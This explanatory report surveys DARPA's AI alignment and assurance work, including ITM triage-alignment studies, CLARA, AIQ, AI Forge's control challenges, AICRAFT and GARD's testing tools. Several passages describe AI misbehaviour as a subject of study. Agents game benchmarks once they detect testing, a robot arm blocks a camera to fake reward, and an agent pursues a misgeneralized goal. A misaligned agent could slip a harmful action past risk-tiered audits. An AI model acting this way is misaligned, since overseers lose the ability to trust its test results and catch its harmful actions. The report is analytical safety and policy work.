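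The team then made the scenarios clearer and added scores for how badly each patient was hurt. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. When the team changed how it measured the attributes and recalculated the results, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new measure was a reasonable improvement, but the team adopted it after seeing a weak result, so the finding on quality of life needs a test on new people.

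*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a later set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the program's evaluation team, contains the best evidence so far. In the study, 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, each saw decisions by an AI set close to their own attributes, an AI set far from them, and a baseline. Alignment correlated with trust, at 0.22 for one attribute and 0.23 for several together. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned AI 85 percent of the time.

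The 85 percent result equals the target for ITM's second phase, which began in April 2025. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, DARPA raised the target from 60 percent. But the medics were choosing between two AIs, so the result doesn't show that they would rather delegate than decide for themselves. The correlation of 0.23 is also small, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings.

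The slides also report that attributes measured in written scenarios predicted what people did in a virtual reality simulation, including the order in which they treated patients. This makes it more likely that the attributes describe the medics themselves and not just how they answer questionnaires.

ITM researchers also studied explanations, as XAI had. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 263 civilians saw AI decisions that either matched or contradicted their own. A match multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Removing explanations seemed to lower trust, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). According to the abstract, explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but the tests of that interaction were far from significant (p = 0.89 and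 0.36).

British military medics tried ITM's methods at two bases in October 2025. The UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) describes the trial's design but gives no results. The attributes it covered included quality of life, so the trial could provide the new test that the American finding needs.

All these studies measure whether people are willing to delegate, not whether they should. People tend to trust someone who agrees with them, and they may do so even when both are wrong. A written scenario without an agreed right answer can't show whether their trust is warranted.

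### Whose values should a system match?

In one of ITM's published examples, a patient who set off a bomb has massive bleeding from the abdomen, and one of the victims has moderate bleeding from the arm. The AI with a high moral judgment target treats the victim first. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for comparing such systems, gives a similar example in which the aligned AI passes over a badly injured thief. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a medic who followed either example in war could be breaking the law.

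The program's defenders have several replies. Researchers need extreme targets to test whether steering works, and nobody has to use them in the field. The British trial included questions about affiliation only when the injuries were comparable, which leaves the medic some discretion. A model without a target still has the tendencies it acquired in training, whereas an explicit target at least lets a commander or a lawyer see the value and reject it.

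The last reply is the strongest, but it is a better argument for making values visible than for copying one person's values. A trusted expert can be prejudiced, tired or wrong about the law, and software could repeat the expert's worst habit thousands of times. ITM has outside advisers on ethical and legal questions (DARPA, 2023), but the alignment score does not test whether the target is acceptable.

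Removing forbidden options before matching the expert's preferences would not be enough to fix the problem in the case of the soldier and the enemy. Treating the soldier first might be right if his internal injuries were more urgent, but the rules forbid favoring him because of his unit. The system would therefore have to exclude a reason rather than an option, and someone would have to be able to check that it had.

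Such a check becomes more necessary as people review fewer of the AI's decisions. Kitware says the second phase enables "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which AI acts without a person reviewing each decision, and extends the work to cybersecurity. Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions must be made within seconds, too fast for human review. If so, any review of the system's values has to happen before anyone uses it.

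### CLARA and reasons that people can check

Automated reasoning software applies logical rules to facts and can record every step. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, the AI industry usually attaches such software loosely to a language model or another learned system, which gives only weak assurance. The program aims to integrate the two tightly.

CLARA opened on February 10, 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. The 24-month program has a feasibility study followed by an optional proof of concept, and DARPA makes all awards as "other transactions". The teams are to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Grosof (2026), the program's manager, presented CLARA as exploratory basic research in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning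 for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*.

A simplified triage system shows how a learned component can work inside a logical one. It has three rules:

1. A patient is urgent if the patient's bleeding is life-threatening.
2. If one patient is urgent and the other is not, treat the urgent patient first.
3. In all other cases, ask the medic.

A neural network uses camera images and vital signs to classify patient B's bleeding as life-threatening and patient A's as not. The reasoning software recommends that the medic treat B first and lists the rules and facts it used. A lawyer can read the rules and confirm that none mentions nationality, unit or moral merit.

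The conclusion follows from the facts, but the facts may be wrong. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the error rates of the learned facts, then

Chance that at least one fact is wrong ≤ e₁ + e₂ + …

This bound holds whether or not the errors are related. If a conclusion rests on two facts, each with an error rate of 2 percent, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 4 percent. With ten such facts, the limit is 20 percent, which is why long chains of reasoning need very reliable learned components.

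Bias can return the same way. If most of the seriously wounded soldiers in the training data were friendly, the network might treat a friendly uniform as a sign of severe bleeding. The rules would still look neutral, and the bias would not appear in the record of the reasoning.

DARPA's case for tight integration is plausible because a checker added at the end can only examine what the model gives it. If a language model translates a situation into logic incorrectly, the checker may approve a valid answer to the wrong question. But an added checker works with existing models, and it works especially well in mathematics, where people can state the problem exactly. War is much harder to describe in rules, and CLARA will have to show that its methods can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for.

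It is too early to judge. DARPA (2026) extended the deadline for proposals to April 17 and moved the planned start to June 22, so teams on that schedule would have worked for less than six months by early December.

### What AIQ would guarantee

The error rates in the triage example were made up. A real system would need evidence for its error rates that remained valid in the field, and AIQ is looking for mathematics that could provide that evidence.

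DARPA's *AIQ* argues that people now test AI with quizzes, but a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. A quiz score is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on a real mission. Patrick Shafto, the program's manager, wants guarantees about generalization, or how a model will perform on untested cases. He says this requires mathematics (DARPA 2024).

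DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the program's broad agency announcement, also attributes some apparent surprises to poor measurement. Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and later work traced the jumps to the choice of scoring method. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent. If the test gives credit only when every step is right, the score rises from 11 to 60 percent.

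The announcement asks for results at three levels:

- **Specific problems.** Researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others.
- **Classes of problems.** They predict performance across a whole type of task, including combinations of skills.
- **Architectures.** They work out which design suits a class of problems, for example whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

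Some teams derive the mathematics and others test it on working models. No organization can lead or join both kinds of team. For specific problems, a prediction should fall within 5 percent of the measured result.

That target is less demanding than it sounds if future questions resemble the test questions. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

P(measured accuracy is off by more than *t*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²)

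for *n* questions drawn independently from the same source. With 738 questions, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the measured accuracy is within five percentage points of the true figure. The formula applies to a model of any size and needs no knowledge of how the model works.

The guarantee assumes that later cases come "from the same source" as the test cases. If the agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin were tested on 738 courses with the coin at the right-hand end, it would get a nearly perfect score and a valid guarantee. It would still ignore the coin if somebody moved it. The mathematics would be correct, but the assumption would no longer hold. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks the same assumption.

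Other methods limit how much a model's answer can change when its input changes. The announcement suggests one based on Lipschitz continuity, which means the output changes by at most *L* times the change in the input. If the correct answer leads the next by 0.8 and *L* is 4, no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse the decision. If the best provable value of *L* is 400, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.002. Such a limit can cover accidents as well as deliberate tampering, the subject of DARPA's GARD and SABER programs. But two sentences that mean the same thing may have very different numerical representations in a model, so a guarantee about small numerical changes may not cover rewording.

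### How far the proofs have come

AIQ has two 18-month phases. SRI International, a research institute in California, received its contract on May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). A team that began that day would have finished the first phase in November 2026.

Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test the theorists' predictions. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes MAGNET, software that will check those predictions on large datasets and full-scale models, including on difficult problems unlike those in the original tests. Kitware also proposed "evaluation cards", which record what someone claims about a model and under what conditions. The cards resemble the claims in an assurance case, and a testing office could use them even if the harder mathematics failed. The company's December 2025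 account does not report that any guarantee has passed such a test.

A theorem from another DARPA-funded project shows how narrow a proof can be. *Generalization of Transformer-Based Neural Quantum States via In-Context Learning* (2026) uses transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to represent quantum systems. Given some examples, the network predicts the output for a new input. The proof assumes that the examples and the new input come independently from the same distribution and that the inputs stay within set limits. It constructs a transformer whose layers imitate the steps of a known algorithm.

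This proves that a transformer with the right internal numbers can do the task. It doesn't prove that ordinary training would find those numbers, or that any existing model has them. The result is useful for understanding what transformers can do, but an officer could not rely on it when deciding whether to field a chatbot.

Supporters of formal guarantees can answer that ordinary testing depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. A proof's assumptions are written down, so testers know what to check before relying on it. AIQ also asks researchers to prove limits on what tests can reveal. A theorem showing that no feasible number of questions could establish a certain property would be valuable, because the Defense Department would know to stop treating a test score as evidence of that property.

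### Reaching today's general-purpose models

ITM's steering methods carry over most easily, because they work by giving instructions and examples to an existing model. McVay and colleagues found that the gains held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. But the methods need a short list of options that software can rate. A general-purpose agent writes its own plan, and the most dangerous option may be one that nobody thought to list.

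AIQ's announcement called for tests on Llama and at least one other open model, such as Phi-2 or Stable Diffusion. Those models are now old, and none of them was built to carry out long tasks as an agent. Statistical guarantees that use only questions and answers can apply to newer commercial models, but methods that need a model's internal numbers can't be used unless the developer shares them. A guarantee for one version would also need checking again after an update, because the updated model is mathematically a different function.

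CLARA's approach suits systems designed around rules from the start. A language model could supply facts to such a system, and the rules could block some of the model's actions, but the guarantee would cover only the actions that had to pass through the rules. If the model could also send messages or run code directly, it could cause harm without going through the reasoning software.

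## How does DARPA fund AI alignment research now?

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which instructed DARPA to lead a program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The plan named NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as partners. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates commercial AI models. DARPA's program became AI Forge. In 2026 DARPA also funded a much smaller alignment project, AICRAFT, which started an argument about whether alignment researchers should take military money.

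DARPA's program managers normally invent their programs, but here the White House chose the subject and the partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* had recommended that the government include AI assurance and security research in the plan. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency had already invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018, and its later AI Forward initiative focused on trustworthiness.

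CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the center will focus on. Misalignment is not among these examples, so AI Forge covers a subject that its partner's testing may not.

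### From a workshop to fifteen challenges

In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on which problems mattered most. On June 1 it published the resulting list of 15 research challenges. DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect many important national security problems because they have no immediate commercial use. Marge made the same point in a slide, writing that the market "will not solve this organically."

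That argument is more convincing for some of the challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without leaking anything between them. But many want agents that stay within their permissions and resist hackers, and companies such as Anthropic already study the inner workings of their models. AI Forge would add the most where the military's conditions are unusual, or where companies have little reason to publish what they find.

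DARPA planned to revise the list every six months. By late November 2026, GovSignals, which runs the program's website, had posted a second agenda with nine challenges and a new heading, AI assurance.

| Research area | First agenda | Second agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of a model's decisions; trace failures that develop over many steps; automate explanations; make agents' plans traceable; evaluate AI-made science | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
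| Control | Make models steerable; record where every component came from; contain agents in sandboxes; correct agents while they run; design tests that predict performance in use | Keep agents within authorized bounds; verify steerability as objectives change; control AI that does research and development on its own |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstand poisoned training data; resist attackers who adapt; protect groups of agents; secure models that keep learning; set common measures | Protect missions from attackers who adapt; keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
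| Assurance | (not a separate area) | Check scientific results that exceed human expertise; keep the case for trusting a system valid over time |

DARPA's alignment work is mostly under the heading "AI control". *AI Forge*, its June agenda, defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. Many alignment researchers use "control" more narrowly, for measures that prevent harm even if a model has the wrong goals. DARPA's heading covers both. DARPA says it aims to produce evidence that today's models behave within limits and to lay the groundwork for human control of more capable ones, but it doesn't promise to solve alignment.

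### Steering, containing and testing an agent

The first control challenge, verifiable steerability, covers two ways a model can fail to do what people intended. In goal misspecification, the training reward does not capture what they want, as with the robot arm that blocked the camera. The other failure is goal misgeneralization, as with the coin agent.

DARPA wants models that know the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. Researchers might get there by further training, by adjusting a model's internal representations, or by building in a measure of its uncertainty. A simple rule for when to ask is

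Ask if *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the model is wrong, *L* is the cost of a mistake and *c* is the cost of stopping to ask. If a mistake costs 1,000 times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever *p* is above 0.1 percent. Everything then depends on the model's estimate of *p*. If the true figure is 2 percent but the model puts it at 0.05 percent, it will go ahead.

Better uncertainty estimates alone wouldn't have stopped the coin agent. It may have been confident in running right, because that had always worked. It would have stopped only if it had detected that the coin's position was unfamiliar and treated this as relevant to its goal. DARPA therefore also asks for tests that give people evidence of whether a model is following their intent.

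Another control challenge is secure sandboxing for agents that may not be trustworthy. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can use. DARPA wants sandboxes whose limits researchers can prove, including limits on the flow of secret information. The difficulty is that checking every action in advance can be slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions during a task and each check takes two seconds, the checks add more than five and a half hours.

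One of the remedies that DARPA suggests is risk-tiered verification, in which only high-stakes actions need approval beforehand. Suppose those are 1 percent of the total. The delay falls to a little over three minutes, and auditors can examine a random 5 percent of the other 9,900 actions afterward. If 20 of those actions are harmful, the auditors have about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one:

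1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If only one action is harmful, the chance that an audit catches it is 5 percent, and by then the damage is done. Auditing after the fact works against repeated misbehavior. Protection against a single disastrous act depends on how well the system sorts actions into high and low stakes, and a misaligned agent might find a harmful action that looks routine.

The last control challenge in the first agenda is predictive evaluation, which concerns how well test results predict performance in use. DARPA objects that current benchmarks are static and that capable agents can "game" them once they learn they are being tested. It wants evaluators to change the conditions suddenly and watch how the agent responds, much as the researchers did when they moved the coin. The results would become part of an assurance case, along with evidence from monitoring and containment.

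DARPA also wants estimates of rare catastrophic failures, which ordinary testing measures poorly. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result means little if the agent behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. Interventions aimed at likely weak points could find a failure in far fewer trials, but finding none would not give the same statistical guarantee.

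One of the robustness challenges concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps changing as it receives new data in the field. DARPA took the position in advance that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", because periodic retraining is often too slow for war. That may be right, but researchers might want to reopen the question, because a model that learns after its tests is not quite the model that the testers assessed. A university could propose ways to protect such learning from an enemy under this challenge, but a proposal to show that commanders should do without it would have been a poor fit.

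### Who picks the projects

AI Forge pays for "Project Ventures", research projects led by universities. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, manages the applications and contracts, and a Governing Council makes the choices. DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the process, which runs as follows:

1. A university joins the program's forum and receives the call for proposals from Riverside Research.
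2. The university submits a short abstract, which Riverside Research passes to the council.
3. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where they present their projects.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for up to 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Two boards sit alongside the council. AI companies make up the Scientific Advisory Board. In Marge's diagram of the program, they contribute computing power and credits for using their models, and receive intellectual property, early software, access to new talent and help with clearances for secure facilities. The National Security Advisory Board represents the agencies that might use the research. It offers problems, use cases and realistic data, and gets demonstrations and prototypes in return.

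DARPA's program page also tells the companies that taking part will improve their "national security credibility" and let them help shape how the government verifies future AI systems. The companies therefore have a stake in the results as well as useful knowledge, and a company could prefer tests that its own models are likely to pass. Companies helped write the first agenda, and DARPA warned universities that company representatives might review their statements of capability. But without the companies, universities would have to study older or smaller models, which was a weakness of AIQ's original plan. Publishing the methods openly is a partial safeguard because other researchers can check them for bias.

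The arrangement also gives up some of what distinguished DARPA's older programs. Fisher could back formal methods against the prevailing view. Companies and agencies set AI Forge's agenda by consensus, and a council makes the awards. Consensus works well for finding problems that many users share, but less well for finding an approach that most of the field has dismissed. Alignment may need such an approach, since nobody knows which of the current ones will work on more capable models.

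The sponsors GovSignals lists include the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office. DOT&E is not on the list, although several of the challenges involve producing evidence for the kind of decision it informs.

### The terms of a Project Venture

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe their abilities and told them to expect projects costing between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher". The first call for proposals was less generous, with a cap of $1.5 million including labor and overhead. These are its main terms, as GovSignals summarized them:

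| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Length | Up to 12 months |
| Budget | At most $1.5 million in the first cycle, not counting cloud computing |
| Applications | One abstract per university in each cycle, on one challenge |
| Who can lead | A US university or military academy |
| Who cannot take part | National laboratories, federally funded research centers, university-affiliated research centers and non-academic federal agencies |
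| Lead researchers | US citizens or permanent residents, with the principal investigator giving at least 20 percent of working time |
| Other foreign researchers | Allowed, with government approval before the pitch phase |
| Results | Permissive open-source licenses, preferably Apache 2.0 |

The money is modest by DARPA's standards. The agency expects to make "several" awards a year. Ten awards at the first-cycle cap would cost $15 million, or about 0.3 percent of DARPA's 2026 funding, though computing would add to the cost.

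A university with a large AI faculty can submit only one abstract, the same as a university with a handful of specialists. University administrators therefore decide which idea goes forward before anyone at DARPA sees it. With only one submission, they will probably favor an established laboratory over a young researcher with a strange proposal.

Alignment researchers also work at AI companies and small nonprofits, which can join only as partners of a university. The citizenship rule excludes some people who would otherwise lead projects, although a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa could still serve as a technical lead. These limits are understandable in a military program but harder to justify for research that everyone involved intends to publish.

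The open-source rule suits alignment research because it lets outsiders check and reuse the methods. But the work must also qualify as fundamental research, so teams may struggle to get the realistic military data that the second board is supposed to offer.

### No announced awards by late November 2026

DARPA received nearly 130 replies from universities to its June request. In August the forum listed 129 participating institutions, from MIT and Berkeley to much smaller universities, but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge* showed that the first cycle had already closed to applications.

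Nobody appears to have announced an award since then. In late November, the forum's website showed none and still listed a new schedule as due on October 23. Some teams may have started work without an announcement, because Riverside Research makes the awards as subcontracts, which can easily go unpublicized. Nearly six months after the request to universities, a second agenda had been published, but no project under the first had been publicly named.

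The calls for proposals and the agenda follow Marge's six-month cycles, but a project can last a year, long enough for models' time horizons to grow about tenfold at METR's November rate. A team that applied in the summer also has to wait for selection and a contract, and by then the council may have rewritten the challenge it set out to address. A team can keep its work more relevant by testing its method on each new model at release, which the promised model credits should make easier.

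### AICRAFT, a much smaller experiment

AICRAFT stands for Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent. It is a seedling, a type of project that DARPA (2025) says lasts six to nine months and moves an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research group, ran AICRAFT.

AICRAFT was based on the idea that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, because they either run experiments themselves or manage the people who do. The United States has many more machine learning engineers than alignment specialists, so AE Studio would supply engineers and managers, and the researchers would only have to do the thinking.

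Applicants had until March 27, 2026, to submit a 500-word abstract with a hypothesis that two weeks of work could test. AE Studio planned to choose six for pilot projects. Each researcher would spend about two hours a week on the pilot and receive $1,000, while the company's engineers put in at least 60 hours. AE Studio would then recommend promising pilots to DARPA for another three months of work. It wanted ideas that had no other outlet because they were too risky for a grant or didn't interest the researcher's employer.

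This is nearly the opposite of AI Forge, because the researchers set the questions and don't need university backing. It also fits AE Studio's view of the field. AE Studio argues on its website that talent and money are concentrated on a few agendas, and that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect current methods to solve the problem before AI reaches human-level generality. If the favored methods are likely to fail, it makes sense to fund many cheap attempts at neglected ones.

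Six pilots are too few to show much about the model itself. If one idea in five is good enough to show promise in a two-week test, the chance that none of the six succeeds is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If only one in twenty is that good, the chance of at least one success is also about 26 percent. Either one success or six failures would therefore leave the underlying success rate very uncertain. To learn whether the engineers had helped, DARPA would also need to know what the same researchers would have achieved without them.

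AICRAFT's results do not appear to be public. In November 2026, AE Studio's web page on its alignment research did not mention the project, and it is unknown whether DARPA extended any of the pilots. A record of the failures would be as useful as a record of the successes, because such quick tests are meant to show which ideas to drop.

### Should alignment researchers take the money?

AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write. One reader objected that militaries are the worst possible users of AI because they want systems that are dangerous by design, and that aligning AI with a military only makes it a better weapon. The reader wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, including peace and respect for the law, and thought an AI safety forum should not host the advertisement.

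Defenders of the project had two main replies. They argued that the Defense Department will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott would only make those systems less safe. They also said that AICRAFT was basic research, in budget category 6.1, and was not intended for any weapon.

A rough formula makes the first disagreement clearer:

Total harm = *N* × (*e* + *i*)

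Here *N* is how often the military uses a system, *e* is the average harm from its errors, and *i* is the average unjustified harm it does when it works as ordered. Better alignment reduces *e* but may increase *N*, because commanders use a tool more when they trust it.

Suppose *e* is 3 and *i* is 2, in any unit of harm, and research cuts *e* to 1. Harm per use falls from 5 to 3, so total harm rises only if use grows by more than two-thirds. If *i* is 20, harm per use falls only from 23 to 21, and 10 percent growth in use is enough to cancel the benefit. Alignment research will not settle how large *i* is. People who trust the US military to act justly will think it is small, or even negative if the military's weapons prevent worse harm. The objector, who condemned recent US military action in Iran and Venezuela, evidently thinks it is large.

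The evidence on how much *N* would grow is mixed. In its January 2026 strategy, the department ordered the rapid fielding of commercial models and accepted "imperfect alignment" as the lesser danger. This suggests that use will grow with or without better assurance, which supports taking part. But the strategy also seems to allow the military to field unpredictable systems, which weakens another of the defenders' arguments, that the military has a strong incentive to solve alignment because it can't field such systems.

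However, faster adoption of AI is one of AI Forge's stated purposes. DARPA's working hypothesis is that research in these areas can speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. NSF assistant director Erwin Gianchandani predicted that the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". AE Studio holds that the kind of alignment that lasts will also make a model more capable. If they are right, the objector was right to expect alignment research to strengthen the military as well as make its systems safer.

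The argument that the military will build AI anyway is also incomplete. It shows that one person's refusal won't stop the technology, but the same is true of almost any harmful project. The argument justifies taking part only if the particular work reduces errors by more than it increases harmful use, and if the researcher would not have done something more valuable instead. AICRAFT does well on the second condition because it required about four hours, while a year leading a Project Venture is a larger commitment.

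Critics may underestimate one strength of the basic research defense. If the results are public, the military can use them no matter who pays for the work, so the objection to military use applies to nearly all published alignment research. Civilian developers can use the results too, since a good method for detecting hidden goals would help with a medical chatbot as much as with a drone.

But the budget category doesn't determine who will use the results, and the funder still influences which questions researchers study. AICRAFT left the questions to the researchers, so the defense fits it fairly well. It fits AI Forge less well, even though that research is also meant to be fundamental, because military and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges and will receive prototypes. Someone with the objector's views could reasonably join AICRAFT and refuse AI Forge. AI Forge is the more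 useful of the two for someone who thinks accidents are the greater danger, because it offers open licenses and access to current models.

### Do military users want safety or obedience?

The objector also worried that a system aligned with a military would simply do as it was told. AI Forge defines control as reliably carrying out human intent, so a drone that perfectly follows an unlawful order meets the definition. None of the five control challenges in the first agenda has refusing such an order as its stated goal, and several require safeguards that do not degrade the mission.

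Much of what DARPA asks for is still what a safety researcher would want, including agents that stop when unsure, stay inside a sandbox, and let people correct or pause them. An agent that ignored its operators would be dangerous even if its builders had the best intentions, but obedience doesn't make an agent safe when the operator is the source of the danger.

There is little direct evidence of what military users want. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael was worried that others might turn the models into weapons, and he could still want the department's own models to be completely obedient. In October a White House task force asked Michael to set up ways of reporting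 AI incidents and commissioned a study of risks that included model control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). These steps show some official interest in failures, but they are too recent to show what the department will do about them.

The objector's remedy was to give AI principles of its own. One defender dismissed this as a wish rather than a technical proposal. That is unfair, because developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is unreliable. AE Studio notes that people find ways around a new model's refusals within hours of its release. A weapon that refused orders on its own judgment could also refuse lawful ones, or misread a situation and abandon the troops it was protecting.

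A more practical approach is to set legal limits outside the model and prevent the operator from changing them. For example, software could block any attack on a hospital on a no-strike list, regardless of the model's output or the operator's instructions. AI Forge's second agenda includes a challenge on keeping agents within "authorized bounds", and methods developed for it could enforce such limits. The limits would not stop every unlawful order, because proportionality takes judgment and a list can be out of date. They would also protect civilians only if the department gave control of them to someone other than the commander who wants to use the weapon.

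## What happens to the work when a program ends?

An AI Forge project lasts up to a year and most DARPA programs last three to five years, so anything useful they produce soon needs a new owner. Transition, the handover of a program's results, succeeds when another organization uses the results and pays to keep them working.

### Who takes over, and what they need

A military service can adopt a vehicle or a sensor through a program of record, a purchasing program with its own place in the budget. A test office can adopt a method for checking weapons. Companies can turn research into products, and anyone can use code that DARPA's teams release as open source. One result may go to several of these recipients.

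A written agreement makes a handover more likely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in 2006 how leading companies use transition agreements. These set the cost, schedule and performance targets that a laboratory must meet before the people who make the product take over.

Money is usually harder to arrange. DARPA pays for research and prototypes, so the recipient has to pay to finish the product, support its users and fix faults. Many technologies get stuck at this point, known as the "valley of death". According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), GAO explained that buyers may want more mature technology than research organizations are willing to fund.

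DARPA could avoid some of these problems by maintaining its own inventions, but it would soon have little time for anything else. If about 75 projects end each year, after ten years it would have three old projects to maintain for each of its roughly 250 employees. The agency faced this choice early. Soon after DARPA was founded, it gave its space programs to NASA, and about half of its staff left for NASA or went back to the military services. A few years later, a senior Pentagon official made DARPA hand its missile defense program to the Army, which upset some of DARPA's managers. *The DARPA Model* describes these losses as occasions when the agency regrouped, often after its greatest successes.

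### What GAO found

In November 2015 GAO published a study of 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO could not say how many had made the transition, because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently and had weak procedures for tracking it. The Potomac Institute, a policy research organization, had recommended a better tracking system in 2001.

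GAO then examined a random sample of 10 programs to see what had helped. The two most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. Ten cases are too few to show how strong either effect is, and GAO left out programs that DARPA had canceled. Still, the findings suggest that assurance research starts with an advantage, because DARPA keeps returning to the subject, and a handicap, because few people are looking to buy tests.

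The study also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. It left transition to program managers but gave them little training for it, and its leaders did not regularly examine the managers' transition plans in their reviews. DARPA mostly stayed out of the Defense Department's special transition programs because it had trouble meeting their requirements within three to five years.

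GAO made three recommendations, and the department declined to carry them out:

- Assess every program's transition strategy at its milestone reviews. The department replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program's life.
- Give program managers more training in transition. The department preferred training tailored to each program, partly because managers serve for such a short time.
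- Publish more technical data from completed programs. The department did not want to make DARPA use its experimental "Open Catalog" or other government repositories.

GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented after a DARPA representative said in 2017 and 2018 that the agency planned no further action. By June 2018, DARPA had moved its transition support staff into a team that reported directly to the director. The move may have helped, but it was not what GAO had recommended.

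The department had a reasonable argument against more reviews. The Potomac Institute had warned that procedures limiting a manager's options or sense of responsibility would probably reduce transitions, and a manager who must name a buyer at every milestone may avoid ideas that nobody wants yet. The department's refusal to publish more is harder to defend for assurance research, at least when the work is unclassified, because a test office can't adopt a method it doesn't know about.

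### GARD's tools found an owner

In February 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program to defend machine learning from manipulated inputs. DARPA's example was a self-driving car whose software read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defenses protected against specific attacks that researchers had defined in advance. GARD's teams looked for defenses against broad categories of attack.

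The program also produced tools for checking whether a defense worked. In December 2021 DARPA publicized two of them:

- Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers run a defense against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the result holds.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defenses. Its attacks include fooling a trained model, corrupting its training data and copying the model.

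GARD's teams also released a benchmark dataset and training materials. IBM had started ART before GARD, and program manager Bruce Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the program "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). DARPA's original announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, names an earlier program manager, Hava Siegelmann.

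The main military recipient of GARD's tools was the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The Defense Department formed the office in 2022, after DARPA had publicized the tools, to speed up the adoption of AI. By March 2024, DARPA had given the CDAO some of the tools and planned to wind GARD down that fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Turek, who had managed XAI, told ClearanceJobs (2024) that the CDAO gave DARPA "a natural transition partner" and could adapt the open-source tools to military needs.

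The transfer went through the CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that develops software for testing AI. Two Six Labs, which developed Armory, described the process in a note on its open-source strategy. In 2023 its engineers copied Armory and began to change it for JATIC. They kept the new version on a closed server because the CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source code. They planned to publish it in place of the original, which they expected to update with little more than bug fixes. As of May 2024, developers could install the public successor, *Armory-library*, with a single command.

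According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* (2025), IBM also worked with JATIC on a military version of ART, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), which concentrates on uses such as drones and surveillance. So the line of tools continued for at least a few months after GARD ended, although the original Armory did not.

It is less clear how much anyone uses Armory and ART. DOT&E, the operational test office, describes both on its website, so it at least knows about them. But there appears to be no public record of a decision to field or reject a weapon because of a test with either tool.

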